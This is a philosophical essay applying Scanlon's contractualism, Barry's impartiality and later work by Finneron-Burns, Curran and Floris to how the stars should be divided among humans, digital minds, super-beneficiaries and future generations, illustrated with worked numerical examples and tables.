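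Guilt is a poor guide to whom people owe duties. Scanlon later proposed a *remorse test*, on which people can identify these parties by noticing when they feel that someone has an objection they can't answer. Elmore feels this way after yelling at a dog over something trivial, and takes it as evidence that people owe dogs something. But a company could design a digital companion that felt nothing but made its users feel guilty, or build a mind that suffered without showing it.

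One can still compare principles for treating systems that may or may not be minds with claims. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with a one in ten chance of being such a mind. If the systems are unrelated, about 100 of them probably are. Each of those would have a full-strength complaint if people ignored it, even if it had seemed unlikely to be a mind. If all 1,000 are copies of one design, probably either all of them have claims or none does, and there is a nine in ten chance that looking after them benefits nobody.

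Cheap precautions for systems that might be minds are hard to reject, whether or not the systems turn out to be minds. Storing an old system costs much less than running it, and if the system is a mind, storage keeps open the chance of running it again. Giving every such system a full share of the stars would be much easier to reject. Known claimants could object to giving up so much for systems that might feel nothing, and companies could gain resources by building things that merely resembled minds. Setting some resources aside until people knew more about which systems are minds would be a reasonable compromise, provided that known claimants had enough in the meantime.

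### Minds made to be content

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may design digital minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. They want a stable arrangement in which neither group mistreats the other, even if digital minds vastly outnumber humans. They think protecting humans this way could be defensible because societies already support groups with expensive needs, and they give the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as examples. They add that the case would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed the arrangement.

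It isn't obvious that the endorsement should count if the designers built it in. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with raising children. Every culture tries to teach children to respect its norms and institutions. Editing genes to give children specific dispositions would be more controversial, even if it were safe and available to everyone, because some people would object to such detailed control over a child's inclinations.

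A mind's endorsement of a principle carries little weight in Scanlon's test, because the mind can have sufficient reason to reject the principle without wanting to act on that reason, as self-sacrificing people do. Scanlon also doesn't treat consent as important in its own right. He appeals to the value of having had a choice to explain why only voluntary promises bind people, and a mind had little choice if its designers fixed its answer in advance.

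Suppose a digital mind, C, needs 1 unit to run. With 10 units it could learn more, make friends and live far longer, but its designers made it want exactly 1. Another mind, D, also wants exactly 1 unit and would get no benefit from a second. D has no complaint about a share of 1 unit. C does, because it is missing out on friendship and a longer life, even though it doesn't mind. (Someone who thinks that well-being consists only in getting what one wants will see no difference between C and D.)

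C might disagree, saying that it has thought carefully about how to live and that a small life is best. Scanlon usually answers that the test depends on generic reasons, not one individual's tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who ignores every warning and climbs a barrier to look at hazardous waste because the warnings made her curious. Her odd preference doesn't show that the warnings were a bad policy.

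But the encyclopedia also describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life altogether. Jeb's outlook is considered and seems reasonable, so he could complain of disrespect if others dismissed it as eccentric. C may be more like Jeb than like the curious woman. If there were a million minds like C, it would also be unclear whether the generic reasons were those of rational beings in general or of minds built like C.

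A principle can respect C's outlook and still protect C. If C has a right to 10 units, it doesn't have to use them all. Others could borrow the spare 9 while C is content with 1, and C could reclaim them if it changed its mind. Anyone confident that C will never want more has little reason to object to this right.

C's contentment doesn't justify the way its designers made it, either. Imagine parents who edit their younger child's genes so that the child will cheerfully hand over its inheritance to the older one. The child's cheerfulness wouldn't make this fair. If it did, anyone could get rid of an objection by redesigning whoever might make it. (It is a further question whether C can complain about its own design if it would otherwise never have existed.)

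Some design of this kind may still be acceptable. Parents are allowed to raise children to follow fair rules, and designers could likewise build minds that willingly accept a division they couldn't reasonably reject anyway. If powerful minds like S are content to leave H the 5 units that H needs to live on, their contentment helps keep a fair division stable. But minds that are content to live on almost nothing while H keeps the rest still have a complaint, and their contentment makes that complaint easier for H to ignore.

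## People and minds that do not yet exist

Most of the beings who would live under a division of the stars don't exist yet, but Scanlon grants them moral claims in his 1998 book. In passages Parfit quotes, Scanlon wrote that contractualism gives no reason to deny moral claims to people who will exist in the future, and that a restriction to human beings alive now "seems obviously too narrow".

Justice as mutual advantage is hard to apply to future people because people who live at different times can't cooperate or exchange anything in kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes. Few people also feel much affection for someone who will be born in a thousand years. Finneron-Burns (2015) argues in *What We Owe to Future People* that neither fact matters to Scanlon's test, which is only whether people could justify their conduct to others, even if those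 others never find out about it.

Future people, such as those born in the year 3000, don't exist yet but will be able to judge reasons, so they don't need trustees. Someone alive now can ask what a person on a depleted planet would have reason to object to, and compare that with the reasons people today have for using up its resources. Needing those resources to live decently is a serious reason, while only wanting cheaper cars is a weak one.

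### What Barry thought each generation owes the next

Barry's argument, as summarized in *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, a lecture outline of his essay, starts from the fundamental equality of human beings. When people live is no more relevant to their claims than where they live, so the vital interests of later people have the same priority as those of people alive now. These interests include food, clean water, housing, health care and education. Later people can't be responsible for the physical conditions they inherit, so it is unjust to leave them worse conditions than people have today.

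Barry also asked what a generation should pass on, and argued that it must be more than the satisfaction of wants. He thought something horrible would have happened to people left with a world of astroturf, plastic trees and electronic birdsong, even if they had learned to like it. He also thought it presumptuous to plan for later people to live by present ideas of a good life. A generation should instead leave the next one an equal opportunity to live well by its own standards. Applied to digital minds, this would rule out providing for them with few resources by designing them to want very little.

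The duty is limited because Barry assumes that the population will not grow. If a later generation lets its numbers grow, it should bear the consequences. Suppose people set aside 1,000 units for a next generation of 100, which then grows to 1,000 people. Each person has 1 unit instead of 10, but on Barry's view the people who set up the reserve owe them nothing more.

The people who choose population growth are often not the ones who face the resulting shortages. Later people also inherit the size of their population from earlier ones. Meijers (2017), in *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers*, distinguishes being to blame for a choice from having to bear its consequences. Governments that expect no rescue have an incentive to keep their populations sustainable, and this was part of Barry's case against open borders. But Meijers finds it hard to hold people to decisions their ancestors made before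 they existed. If a population becomes unsustainable despite the incentive, the descendants may still have a claim to help.

Reasonable rejection seems to support that claim. Like copies made in breach of a limit on copying, minds born into an overcrowded star system aren't to blame for the crowding. They could reasonably reject a rule that left them to die, at least if others could save them and still have enough for themselves. Barry's limit makes more sense as a warning to anyone thinking of making too many minds than as an answer to minds that already exist.

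### Parfit's two energy policies

John Stuart Mill thought that every injustice wrongs some "assignable person". Barry (1999) objects in a note to *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* that this would make it impossible to treat future generations unjustly, since they are hardly assignable. But dropping Mill's requirement is not enough, because someone still has to have the complaint.

Parfit showed how hard it can be to find that person. He imagined a community choosing between two energy policies. The "selfish policy" would be somewhat better for people now but would greatly lower the quality of life more than a century later. Some invented numbers make the problem clearer:

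| | Welfare of each person now | Welfare of each person in 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish policy | 85 | 40 |
| Other policy | 80 | 80 |

The *non-identity problem* casts doubt on whether the later people could object to losing 40 points. The two policies would lead people to meet different partners and have children at different times. A child conceived even a month later comes from a different egg and is a different person. After 150 years, the people alive under the selfish policy would never have existed under the other one. If a life at 40 is still worth living, the selfish policy isn't worse for any of them.

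The people who would have had 80 points can't object either, because they never exist under the selfish policy. The only personal reason left is that people alive now would lose 5 points under the other policy, so the selfish policy seems to pass Scanlon's test.

Parfit believed there were strong reasons against the selfish policy, and concluded that Scanlon should admit impersonal reasons. Existing people could then reject any principle that permits the selfish policy, on the grounds that the policy makes things go much worse. He expected this change to make little difference to most contractualist reasoning, because people can usually object directly to how a principle affects someone.

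Scanlon was less worried about the non-identity problem. Finneron-Burns reports that he thought it concerned when someone has been wronged, not who can be wronged. She replies that the two questions are connected, because if contractualists can't give a single example of a wronged future person, they have hardly shown that wronging one is possible. The problem would come up constantly in space, because a treaty dividing the stars would affect which humans were born there and which digital minds were built.

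### Complaints that belong to a position

The philosopher Rahul Kumar gives an answer that does not rely on impersonal reasons, and Finneron-Burns defends and extends it. On this view, wronging people is different from making them worse off. What others owe people depends on the type of position they will be in, whichever individuals fill it. A builder who leaves a staircase unsafe wrongs whoever falls down it, even without knowing who that will be.

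This fits Scanlon's use of generic reasons. In the energy case, someone living now has 85 points under the selfish policy and someone living in 150 years has 40, while both have 80 under the other policy. A loss of 40 is a much stronger objection than a loss of 5, so the selfish policy fails.

Finneron-Burns rejects one possible defense of the selfish policy, which is that the people living at 40 also have an interest in existing that only this policy serves. She argues that nobody is ever in the position of not existing. Following Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence makes it possible to have interests and so isn't an interest itself. And if people could reject principles for preventing their existence, no principle would survive, because even a rule about going for walks affects who is born.

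Kumar's answer works best when somebody will fill the position whatever people decide. In an example from Finneron-Burns, Hilary knows that any child she conceives this summer will be born blind. If waiting would avoid this, it would make her next child better off, whoever that child turns out to be. But if any child she could ever have would be blind, waiting would only leave the position empty. The child would still have a burden, but couldn't say that another child in its place would have been spared. Hilary may have done nothing wrong if she took the burden seriously and can give the child a good life.

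Similar reasoning applies to C, the digital mind that could use 10 units but whose designers made it want only 1. If they could just as easily have made a mind that wanted more, whoever was in C's position would have been better off, so C can complain about its design. If no other design would have worked, that complaint mostly disappears, but C can still object to getting only 1 unit when 9 more are available. Its designers can't answer that they would never have made it on better terms, because C doesn't owe them part of its share in return for existing. A company therefore couldn't avoid a fair division by creating minds only on condition that they accept a poor one.

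Parfit's supporters might suspect that appealing to positions reintroduces impersonal reasons under another name, because a position can't suffer and the loss of 40 points comes from comparing two different groups of people. They seem partly right. The objection is personal, since bad air and poor food are burdens in somebody's own life, but its size depends on what other people would have had. Scanlon's test often ignores who will end up in which position, but in the energy case no later person could have lived under both policies.

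The comparison is even harder when the policies lead to different numbers of people. Suppose the selfish policy gave 40 points each to ten billion people and the other gave 80 each to one billion. Nine billion fewer people would exist under the second policy, and people who never exist cannot complain about it. Contractualism therefore seems to favour the smaller, better-off population, while a utilitarian would prefer the larger one because its total is 400 billion points rather than 80 billion.

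### Minds that nobody creates

The same reasoning applies to S, the super-beneficiary. Suppose S doesn't exist yet, and H has all 100 units and could create S. Half the units would bring S 50,000 points of welfare, so a utilitarian would want H to create S and give it all 100. Finneron-Burns writes about humans, but on her account an S that never exists has no standpoint from which to object, and nobody can object on its behalf.

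Existing people might want S as a friend, need its help to cure a disease, or hope to become a mind like S one day. A principle that forbade anyone to create such minds would have to be justifiable to these people. But their reasons concern their own lives, so the 50,000 points that S would have enjoyed do not strengthen those reasons. Parfit's revision could change this by letting people object that an outcome is worse. If a world without S is worse because it contains less welfare, anyone could then reject a principle that let H leave S uncreated.

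Other people could object to creating S. Once S exists, it has claims like anyone else, and H can't cancel them by saying that H could have left S uncreated. S would win some conflicts, such as when one unowned unit of energy would give H a day of life or S a year. H can foresee this, so H has the same kind of objection to creating S as to unlimited copying, unless the creator supports S entirely from the creator's own share.

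Existing people can limit the creation of super-beneficiaries without wronging the ones that never exist. But if they create one and then give it less than it could reasonably demand, they wrong it.

Under contractualism, the people dividing the long-term future could leave almost all of space empty. Finneron-Burns says that human extinction might be bad but wouldn't be an injustice, since there would be nobody to whom it was unjust. Existing people could still object to compulsory sterilisation, because it would take away control of their bodies and the chance to have children. Someone who thinks an empty universe would be a terrible waste needs an impersonal reason to say so.

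Creating a mind that lives in agony is wrong on this view, because that mind would exist and could object. So contractualism can forbid creating miserable lives without requiring people to create happy ones. Philosophers call this pair of judgements *the Asymmetry*, and Finneron-Burns treats it as one of the main tests for any theory of what people owe the future.

### A small chance of losing fifty years

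Even people who are certain to exist may have weak complaints, because nobody knows exactly how a decision will affect them. One can measure a complaint *ex ante*, by a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what actually happens to someone, whoever that turns out to be.

Suppose a principle gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of losing 50 years of life. Fifty years is about 26.3 million minutes, so each person's ex ante complaint is about losing roughly 26 minutes of expected life. If the principle affects a billion people who run separate risks, about 1,000 of them will lose 50 years, and each of them has an ex post complaint about that full loss.

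Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* gives an example in which the two readings conflict. Exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease, and nobody can find out who. A pill would save that person but make everyone feel sick, which each of them thinks is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, everyone has reason to reject the pill. Ex post, the person who would die without it has a much stronger complaint than anyone who would feel sick.

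### Weak claims to help

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that on either reading, far-future people usually have very weak claims to help. Her target is longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to improving the very far future. Longtermists point out that the future could contain a vast number of people, at least 100 trillion on one conservative estimate, so even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects could do an enormous amount of good.

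In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, it would save 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment.

Ex ante, each patient stands to gain almost certain survival. Each citizen stands to gain a one-in-two-million chance of survival, or about 13 minutes of expected life if 50 years are at stake. Pairwise comparison therefore favours the patients.

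Letting numbers count changes this only if such a small risk is relevant to a nearly certain death. Curran uses Voorhoeve's test to argue that it isn't. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross anyway. Since he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's large one, his risk is irrelevant to the child's by this test. The citizens' risks are irrelevant to the patients' deaths for the same reason.

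The ex post reading looks more promising for the citizens, because 50 deaths seem to outweigh ten. Curran accepts this if each citizen runs a separate risk. But the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so the research can't save exactly 50 people. There are instead 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.99995 per cent because the research is so unlikely to make a difference. The ex post reading therefore also favours the patients, since Arthur can't tell them that other people will die if he saves them when he is almost certain that nobody will.

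Curran says the argument also covers theories in which relevant claims balance each other instead of adding up, so it probably applies to Scanlon's 2025 account. She assumes that future people have ordinary complaints despite the non-identity problem. Their complaints may therefore be too weak to matter much, even if Kumar's answer to that problem succeeds completely.

Curran argues that even when the risks to future people aren't small, the strength of their claims depends on how much anyone can reduce those risks, and people can rarely change the distant future with much confidence. She allows that future people's claims might have extra weight if those people would otherwise be badly off.

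Another reply is to ask about relevance before applying the discount. The citizens' deaths are clearly relevant to the patients' deaths, so the citizens' claims could be added up and discounted, and the total would beat the patients' ten. Curran thinks this would forbid far too much. Suppose a new flight path would save a great many travellers time, but with a minute risk that a plane would fall on the only inhabitant of an island. Inconvenience isn't relevant to death, so on this ordering no amount of saved time could justify even that risk.

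A harder case for Curran is a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing ten million people in a city. The government can either remove the danger or pay for treatment that will save one man, Donald. Her argument seems to favour Donald, though most people would want the government to protect the city. She suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects. Each project will probably save nobody, but a country that prepares for enough floods, earthquakes and eruptions will almost certainly save someone eventually.

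She doubts that the same defence could justify far-future projects, because it would require too many of them. If each project had the same chance of success as Arthur's research, independently of the others, it would take about six million projects for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Curran admits that the defence has gaps. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but each complaint in its favour would still be weaker than Donald's. A useless project could also be defended as part of a programme that is justifiable without it. She therefore adds that engineers already know how to build houses that survive earthquakes. The main doubt is whether an earthquake will come, and that becomes more likely over a longer period. But people don't become more confident of steering the far future by waiting longer. This is a better answer, though it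 would weaken if people learned to steer more reliably. Curran thinks a plausible theory should at least permit work on catastrophic risks and shouldn't permit letting a man die to keep a train on time, but she says there may be no theory that can consistently do both.

### People who are only expected

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, asks what moral status later people have today. Suppose people now choose trivial benefits for themselves over protecting people 2,000 years from now against climate change. A generation in between happens to solve the problem, so nobody suffers. Floris thinks the people who chose this still wronged those later people by ignoring their claims. That is hard to explain if later people have rights only once they exist. Floris therefore calls them *expected persons*, who have moral status now because they are sufficiently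 likely to exist. Similarly, people can respect the wishes of the dead, who don't exist now either.

Expected persons have a lower status than present ones on this view. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, much as the opportunity to provide education matters only because education does, so Floris infers that being a person is worth more than being an expected one. Later people's basic interests can still override present people's trivial ones, but people alive now come first when the interests are equally weighty. Resources that could either feed starving people or pay for trivial benefits should go to the starving.

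The inference is doubtful. A hotel keeps a room for tomorrow's guest only because the guest will arrive, but that doesn't make the guest less important than tonight's. Floris agrees that later people will have equal status once they exist, and a lasting division of the stars would still bind them then. Barry gives no such priority to the present. Floris also leaves open whether people have less status the less likely they are to exist. If they do, anyone who also discounts their complaints because they might not exist counts that uncertainty twice.

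An S that people have decided not to create gains nothing from this view. Floris distinguishes expected persons from merely possible ones, who could exist but won't, and the decision whether to create an S helps determine which kind it is.

### A settlement that fixes later shares

Curran makes an exception for acts that are highly likely to affect the future, such as leaving money in trust. She doesn't discuss the division of the stars, but a lasting division seems to fall under the exception. Suppose a treaty gives every star to its first owners, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it will still be in force when later people need energy. If it is, they will have no share, and each of them will live 50 years less than under a treaty that kept a reserve. Each person's expected loss is therefore 45 years, about 900,000 times the loss of 26 minutes. Ex post, their complaint is only 10 per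 cent weaker than a complaint about a certain loss. First owners who would give up only a surplus have no comparable complaint.

Her argument still applies to many individual efforts. A campaigner with a one-in-a-million chance of changing the treaty is in much the same position as Arthur, and by her reasoning should help the patients first. The negotiators who choose the terms are in a different position. Scanlon's test also applies to the terms, so later people could reject unfair ones even if no single campaigner could have done much about them.

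These complaints weaken if the treaty is likely to collapse. The table is based on the assumptions that the treaty has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in each century and that people living after a collapse would get fair shares.

| Years after the treaty | Chance that it is still in force | Expected loss for someone who would lose 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 49.5 years |
| 10,000 | 37% | 18 years |
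| 100,000 | 0.004% | 19 hours |

On these figures, people 100,000 years from now could hardly object to the treaty. But an AI system that enforced it from many places at once could make the treaty far less likely to collapse, and those people's complaints would stay close to full strength. The harder people make it to undo a division, the more future people they have to justify it to. An expiry date would weaken the complaints only if later people could change the shares when the date came, and they might not be able to if the first owners had become too strong by then.

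A lasting division might also fail only a few people, without anyone knowing in advance who they would be. Suppose that one later person in a million is born in a star system with too little energy and loses 50 years of life. Ex ante, each later person's expected loss is only 26 minutes, and a slightly richer life for everyone could make up for that. But if a trillion people live under the division, about a million of them will lose 50 years. Unlike Arthur's catastrophe, such a loss is almost certain to happen to someone.

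The ex post reading seems better suited to this case. Curran's ex ante reading requires us to identify people in the same way whatever the outcome, which is very difficult when a treaty changes who is born. If complaints attach to positions, as Kumar proposes, whoever is born in the barren system can object.

Later minds don't necessarily have a strong claim to a larger reserve. Curran notes that even reliable ways of helping future people may do little for each of them. Bringing all human progress forward by five years, for instance, might improve each life only slightly. A larger reserve of stars might not improve any life if the number of minds grew to match it, and the extra minds would have had no complaint if nobody had created them. Later minds can demand that each of them has enough. If a treaty set aside a million galaxies but let the population grow until each mind could barely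 run, those minds would have a complaint. A much smaller reserve, with a limit on how many minds could be created, would avoid it.

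## Which divisions survive the test

Some people who disagree about what to do with the galaxies may want nothing for themselves. Suppose one group, the fillers, thinks an empty galaxy is a terrible waste and wants to fill it with happy minds, while another, the preservers, wants to leave most galaxies untouched. Both may care more about this than about their own comfort. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on many views that value creating good new lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe.

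If ideals like these were grounds for rejection, fillers could reject every division that left galaxies empty and preservers could reject all the others, so probably no division would survive. Barry and Scanlon both refuse to count such ideals, but for different reasons.

### Barry's case for neutrality

Philosophers call a view about what makes a life or a world go well a *conception of the good*. Barry thought that basic institutions should be neutral between such conceptions. His argument, which draws on scepticism and equality, runs roughly like this:

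1. People have equal moral standing, and they want to live under basic rules that everyone can freely accept.
2. Intelligent people have argued about the good for centuries, often under favourable conditions, without reaching agreement.
3. So nobody can be certain enough of one conception of the good to justify imposing it on people who reject it.
4. If nobody can show that one conception is better than the others, treating people as equals means not basing the rules on any of them.
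5. So people can reasonably reject basic rules that rest on a particular conception of the good.

The second and third steps follow Voorhoeve's account in *Mill and Barry on the Foundations of Liberal Rights*. Cross explains equality's role in the fourth.

People can still compare divisions, because some things are useful on almost any conception of the good. Barry's examples include liberal rights, health, income and education. Energy and territory seem to belong on the list too. Everyone could get a share and decide what to do with it, so a filler could build minds around one star while a preserver left another alone.

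That arrangement doesn't suit everyone equally. A preserver who thinks nobody should own a galaxy gains little from owning one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* gives a similar example about religion. Some non-Christians would rather have a law that gives Sunday a special place than one that gives no religious day a special place, because they think the second favours secularism. Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, describes a suspicion that this kind of impartiality is a sham, since it tends to promote the individual freedom that liberals already like.

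The main objection is that many people can't accept the scepticism. Barry had criticised John Stuart Mill for defending liberal rights by appeal to thinking and choosing for oneself, which not everyone values much. The early Christian monk John Cassian, for instance, held that a monk should do nothing without his master's permission. Voorhoeve makes the same kind of criticism of Barry. Catholic doctrine holds that people can know God with certainty by human reason, so a Catholic who accepted Barry's third step would have to give up a central belief. A filler who is sure that trillions of happy lives would be good is in the same position.

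Barry's defenders could say that people seeking an agreement can keep their beliefs and only have to stop treating them as decisive during the search. But a filler who thinks that a wrong decision would lose trillions of lives will want to know why agreement should take priority.

Limiting the scepticism to the good is also a problem, because intelligent people have argued about justice for centuries too. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection to Political Liberalism* makes this point against a related theory, arguing that people can reasonably disagree even about the commitment to reciprocity on which that theory rests. If disagreement excludes the fillers' ideal, it may also exclude Barry's belief in equality. Barry could answer that every theory has to start somewhere, but then his argument would depend mostly on equality and little on scepticism.

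### Why Scanlon leaves ideals out

In a passage from his 1998 book, quoted in Munoz-Dardé's *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (2019), Scanlon considers people who want to preserve the Grand Canyon, the rain forests or a species because these things are valuable in themselves. He allows that their ideals may be right, and that there may even be a serious moral reason not to destroy such things. But that reason doesn't come from what people owe to one another, so he doesn't count it as a ground for rejecting a principle.

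The restriction to personal reasons limits people who want to preserve things more in space than on Earth. People who visit the Grand Canyon can object on their own behalf to losing it, but a distant galaxy may never have visitors or be seen clearly enough for anyone to miss it. In that case, people who want to preserve it have almost no personal reason to offer, however much they care.

Preservers and fillers can still reject some rules, because people have personal reasons to want control over their own projects. A preserver could reject a rule that took away any star its owner didn't use. A filler could reject a rule that forbade all new minds, though other people could insist on limits to copying. But neither can make a claim on anyone else's share. If there were a trillion equal shares, even a preserver who had given up everything else for preservation could protect only a trillionth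 of the stars.

This disadvantages people whose motives are often admirable. Someone who wants a star in order to live longer has a ground for rejection, while someone who would gladly die to keep the star untouched doesn't. Parfit would let both appeal to how good or bad the outcome would be. But that would bring back the original deadlock unless people could settle whether an untouched galaxy is better than a full one. Parfit might say that only true claims about value should count, but people would still have to agree on which claims were true before they could use the test.

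Munoz-Dardé suggests a more modest contractualism, which would still require people to justify policies to each individual but would also let impersonal values constrain policy directly. Accepting it means giving up Scanlon's hope of deriving this whole part of morality from what individuals can say to one another, and with it his explanation of why fairness belongs in the theory while natural beauty doesn't. She also describes an impersonal value that would matter only when individual claims were evenly balanced. Ideals could likewise determine what happens to resources, such as the stars, that nobody has a strong personal claim to.

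### Six candidate rules

Neither Barry nor Scanlon tested rules for dividing the stars, so the verdicts below extend their views. Suppose there are 100 units, and that H and S are alive now and each need 5 units for a full life. Twenty ordinary digital minds will exist later whatever anyone decides, and each will need 1 unit. S still gets 1,000 points of welfare from a unit, far more than anyone else does.

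| Rule | H gets | S gets | Each later mind gets | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the highest welfare yield | 0 | 100 | 0 | H and the later minds have nothing to live on |
| Shares by power, if S can take everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | H and the later minds have nothing to live on |
| Equal shares for everyone alive now | 50 | 50 | 0 | The later minds have nothing to live on |
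| Equal shares for every mind, whenever it exists | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | H and S fall short, while the later minds have far more than they need |
| A floor for everyone, with the rest open to S | 5 | 75 | 1 | Everyone else depends on S |
| 20 units held back, with the rest split equally now | 40 | 40 | 1 | S loses 35,000 points so that H can have 35 units more than it needs |

Giving everything to S fails because a much less costly alternative is available. The others need only 25 units between them, and S would still have 75. S can complain of losing 25,000 points, but H's need is urgent and S's isn't. The rule of shares by power gives the same result for a worse reason, since S's strength isn't something H has any reason to respect. (With more equal fallbacks, bargaining would treat H better, but the later minds would still have nothing to bargain with.)

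The later minds can object to equal shares for the living, even though that division looks fair to H and S. They would have nothing to live on, and their claims differ from those of H and S only in coming later. Scanlon's 1998 book, in another passage quoted by Munoz-Dardé, allows people to reject a principle simply because it arbitrarily favours some people's claims over other people's identical ones. H and S would each need to give up only 10 units to meet the later minds' needs.

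H could reasonably reject a rule that included the later minds as equals. Dividing 100 units among 22 minds gives each about 4.5, which would leave H short of a full life while every later mind had more than four times what it needed. The rule also depends on how many minds will come later, which nobody knows. If 2,000 came instead of 20, each share would be about 0.05 units, and everyone would fall short. Nobody could apply the rule without a limit on how many minds could ever exist, because no share would be small enough to be safe and people alive now couldn't use anything.

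A guaranteed floor deals with the most urgent complaints, but its height matters a lot. H could reject a floor that barely kept it alive when 70 units were left after everyone's needs were met. Even with a floor high enough for a full life, H has to worry about what S will do with the other 70. If S owns every launch site and repair yard, H may be entitled to 5 units but have no way of keeping them.

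Reserving part of the stock protects later minds only if the part is large enough and somebody guards it. In the example, 20 units are just enough. S could object to the equal split of the remaining 80, because H's last 35 units give H only 35 points of welfare and would give S 35,000. The later minds could object too, since they have only just enough while H has eight times what it needs.

The last two rules work better together. A division could give every mind enough for a full life whenever it exists, reserve what later minds will need, and limit how many minds people may create. That accounts for 30 of the 100 units. The test gives much less guidance on the other 70. If H and S each have 40 units and 30 of H's units move to S, H would lose 30 points and S would gain 30,000. H could reply that the extra units give it some independence from S. Neither is in need, and it isn't obvious whose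 reason is sufficient.

### 99.99 per cent for super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing all resources. Policy A gives everything to humans, B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They calculate that a total utilitarian would find C about 99.99 per cent as good as B, and suggest that ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as A. Both sides should then be glad to trade some chance of their favourite policy for a better chance of C.

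Humans could do so well under policy C because the stock is enormous. Just 0.01 per cent of the sun's output is about 200,000 times the energy that reaches the Earth in sunlight, and humans would have far more if the stock included other stars. In the small example, 0.01 per cent of 100 units is a hundredth of a unit, and H needs five units for a full life. Policy C gives H enough only if the stock is at least 50,000 units.

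The percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether humans have a strong complaint. If C gives every human a long and comfortable life, humans can't raise the objection that people facing starvation could. They also can't object just because super-beneficiaries have more, unless the gap gives those beings power over them or shows that the rule gives human claims less weight.

But the estimate of 90 per cent depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to humans. It is plausible if people mainly want comfort, but much less plausible if more energy gives them extra years of good life. In that case, a human might live only a ten-thousandth as long under C as under A.

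Suppose C gave each human 10,000 years. Raising the human share to 1 per cent would give each human a million years, and the super-beneficiaries would keep about 99 per cent of what they had under C. They would lose far more welfare in total than humans would gain, because they get so much more welfare from the same energy. Even so, it isn't clear that a being that loses a hundredth of an immense life has a stronger complaint than a human whose life could be 100 times as long. Shulman and Bostrom chose their figures to show that a compromise could please both sides, not to work out what humans are owed.

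All three policies could also be unfair to digital minds that aren't super-beneficiaries. An old mind that needs as much energy as a human gets nothing under any of them, and animals get nothing unless somebody else feeds them. The old mind could reasonably reject all three, because it needs the same guaranteed floor as a human, and with so much energy available, providing that floor would take very little from the others.

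Humans can also complain that their wealth would be insecure. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give an enormous digital majority political control, including over transfer payments and property rights. That majority could vote next year to take back the 0.01 per cent. Humans would stay rich only as long as the majority allowed it, and they have strong reasons to want more security than that. A larger share wouldn't solve the problem, because the majority could take that as well.

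Shulman and Bostrom recommend C as a hedge against moral error, a way of respecting different moral views, and a response to strategic and political realities. A majority that became certain of utilitarianism and had nothing to fear from humans would lose most of those reasons. But if humans can reasonably reject a division that leaves them too little to live on, their claim doesn't depend on the majority's doubts, though the majority might still ignore it.

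One of Shulman and Bostrom's answers to this difficulty is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They also propose asking whether we would accept the same safeguards among non-digital beings.

Human control over everything would fail that test. If eight billion humans could veto every law that governed trillions of digital minds, each of those minds could object to living under rules it had no real say in. A narrower veto would be easier to defend. Each group could block laws that took away its basic share or legal protection, and other matters could go to a vote. Both groups would give up some power, but neither would have to rely entirely on the other's goodwill.

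### Group prioritarianism

Group prioritarianism, a theory from 2024, is meant to protect humanity using welfare alone, which standard welfare theories have trouble doing. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that human's welfare. Replacing the human would raise both total and average welfare. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't protect the human, because ten very good new lives still add more than the human life did. The same reasoning applies to each remaining human until none are left.

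The new theory adds up the welfare of each *group* and makes further gains to a group count for less as its total rises. Suppose humans get *x* per cent of the resources and super-beneficiaries get *y* per cent. Humans get 1 point of welfare for each per cent, and super-beneficiaries get 1,000. If the moral value of a group's welfare is its square root, the best division has the highest value of

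√*x* + √(1,000*y*), where *x* + *y* = 100.

At the best division, moving a tiny amount in either direction makes no difference. Calculus gives the condition

1 / (2√*x*) = √1,000 / (2√*y*), so *y* = 1,000*x*.

Humans therefore get 100/1,001 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient instead, humans would get about 0.01 per cent, a split like the one in policy C.

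A logarithm gives a very different answer. The quantity to maximise is now

ln *x* + ln(1,000*y*) = ln *x* + ln *y* + ln 1,000.

The last term is the same for every division, so the efficiency of super-beneficiaries doesn't affect which division has the highest sum. The sum is highest when *x* and *y* are both 50. Nash's bargaining solution gives the same division when neither side would get anything without a deal, because maximising the sum of the logarithms also maximises the product.

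So humanity's share could be a thousandth or a half, depending on a curve that nobody can observe. Contractualists also have to judge how much being worse off matters, and they do so less precisely, but they can consider what each individual would have to live with. In the small example, the square root gives H a tenth of a unit when it needs 5, and the formula doesn't guarantee H a full life.

The logarithm can disadvantage the other side just as much. Suppose there are 100 humans and ten trillion digital minds, and each group gets half. Each human then gets 100 billion times as much as each digital mind. If the digital minds were short of energy, any of them could reasonably reject this division, because a half that is fair to the group can still leave a member with too little to live on.

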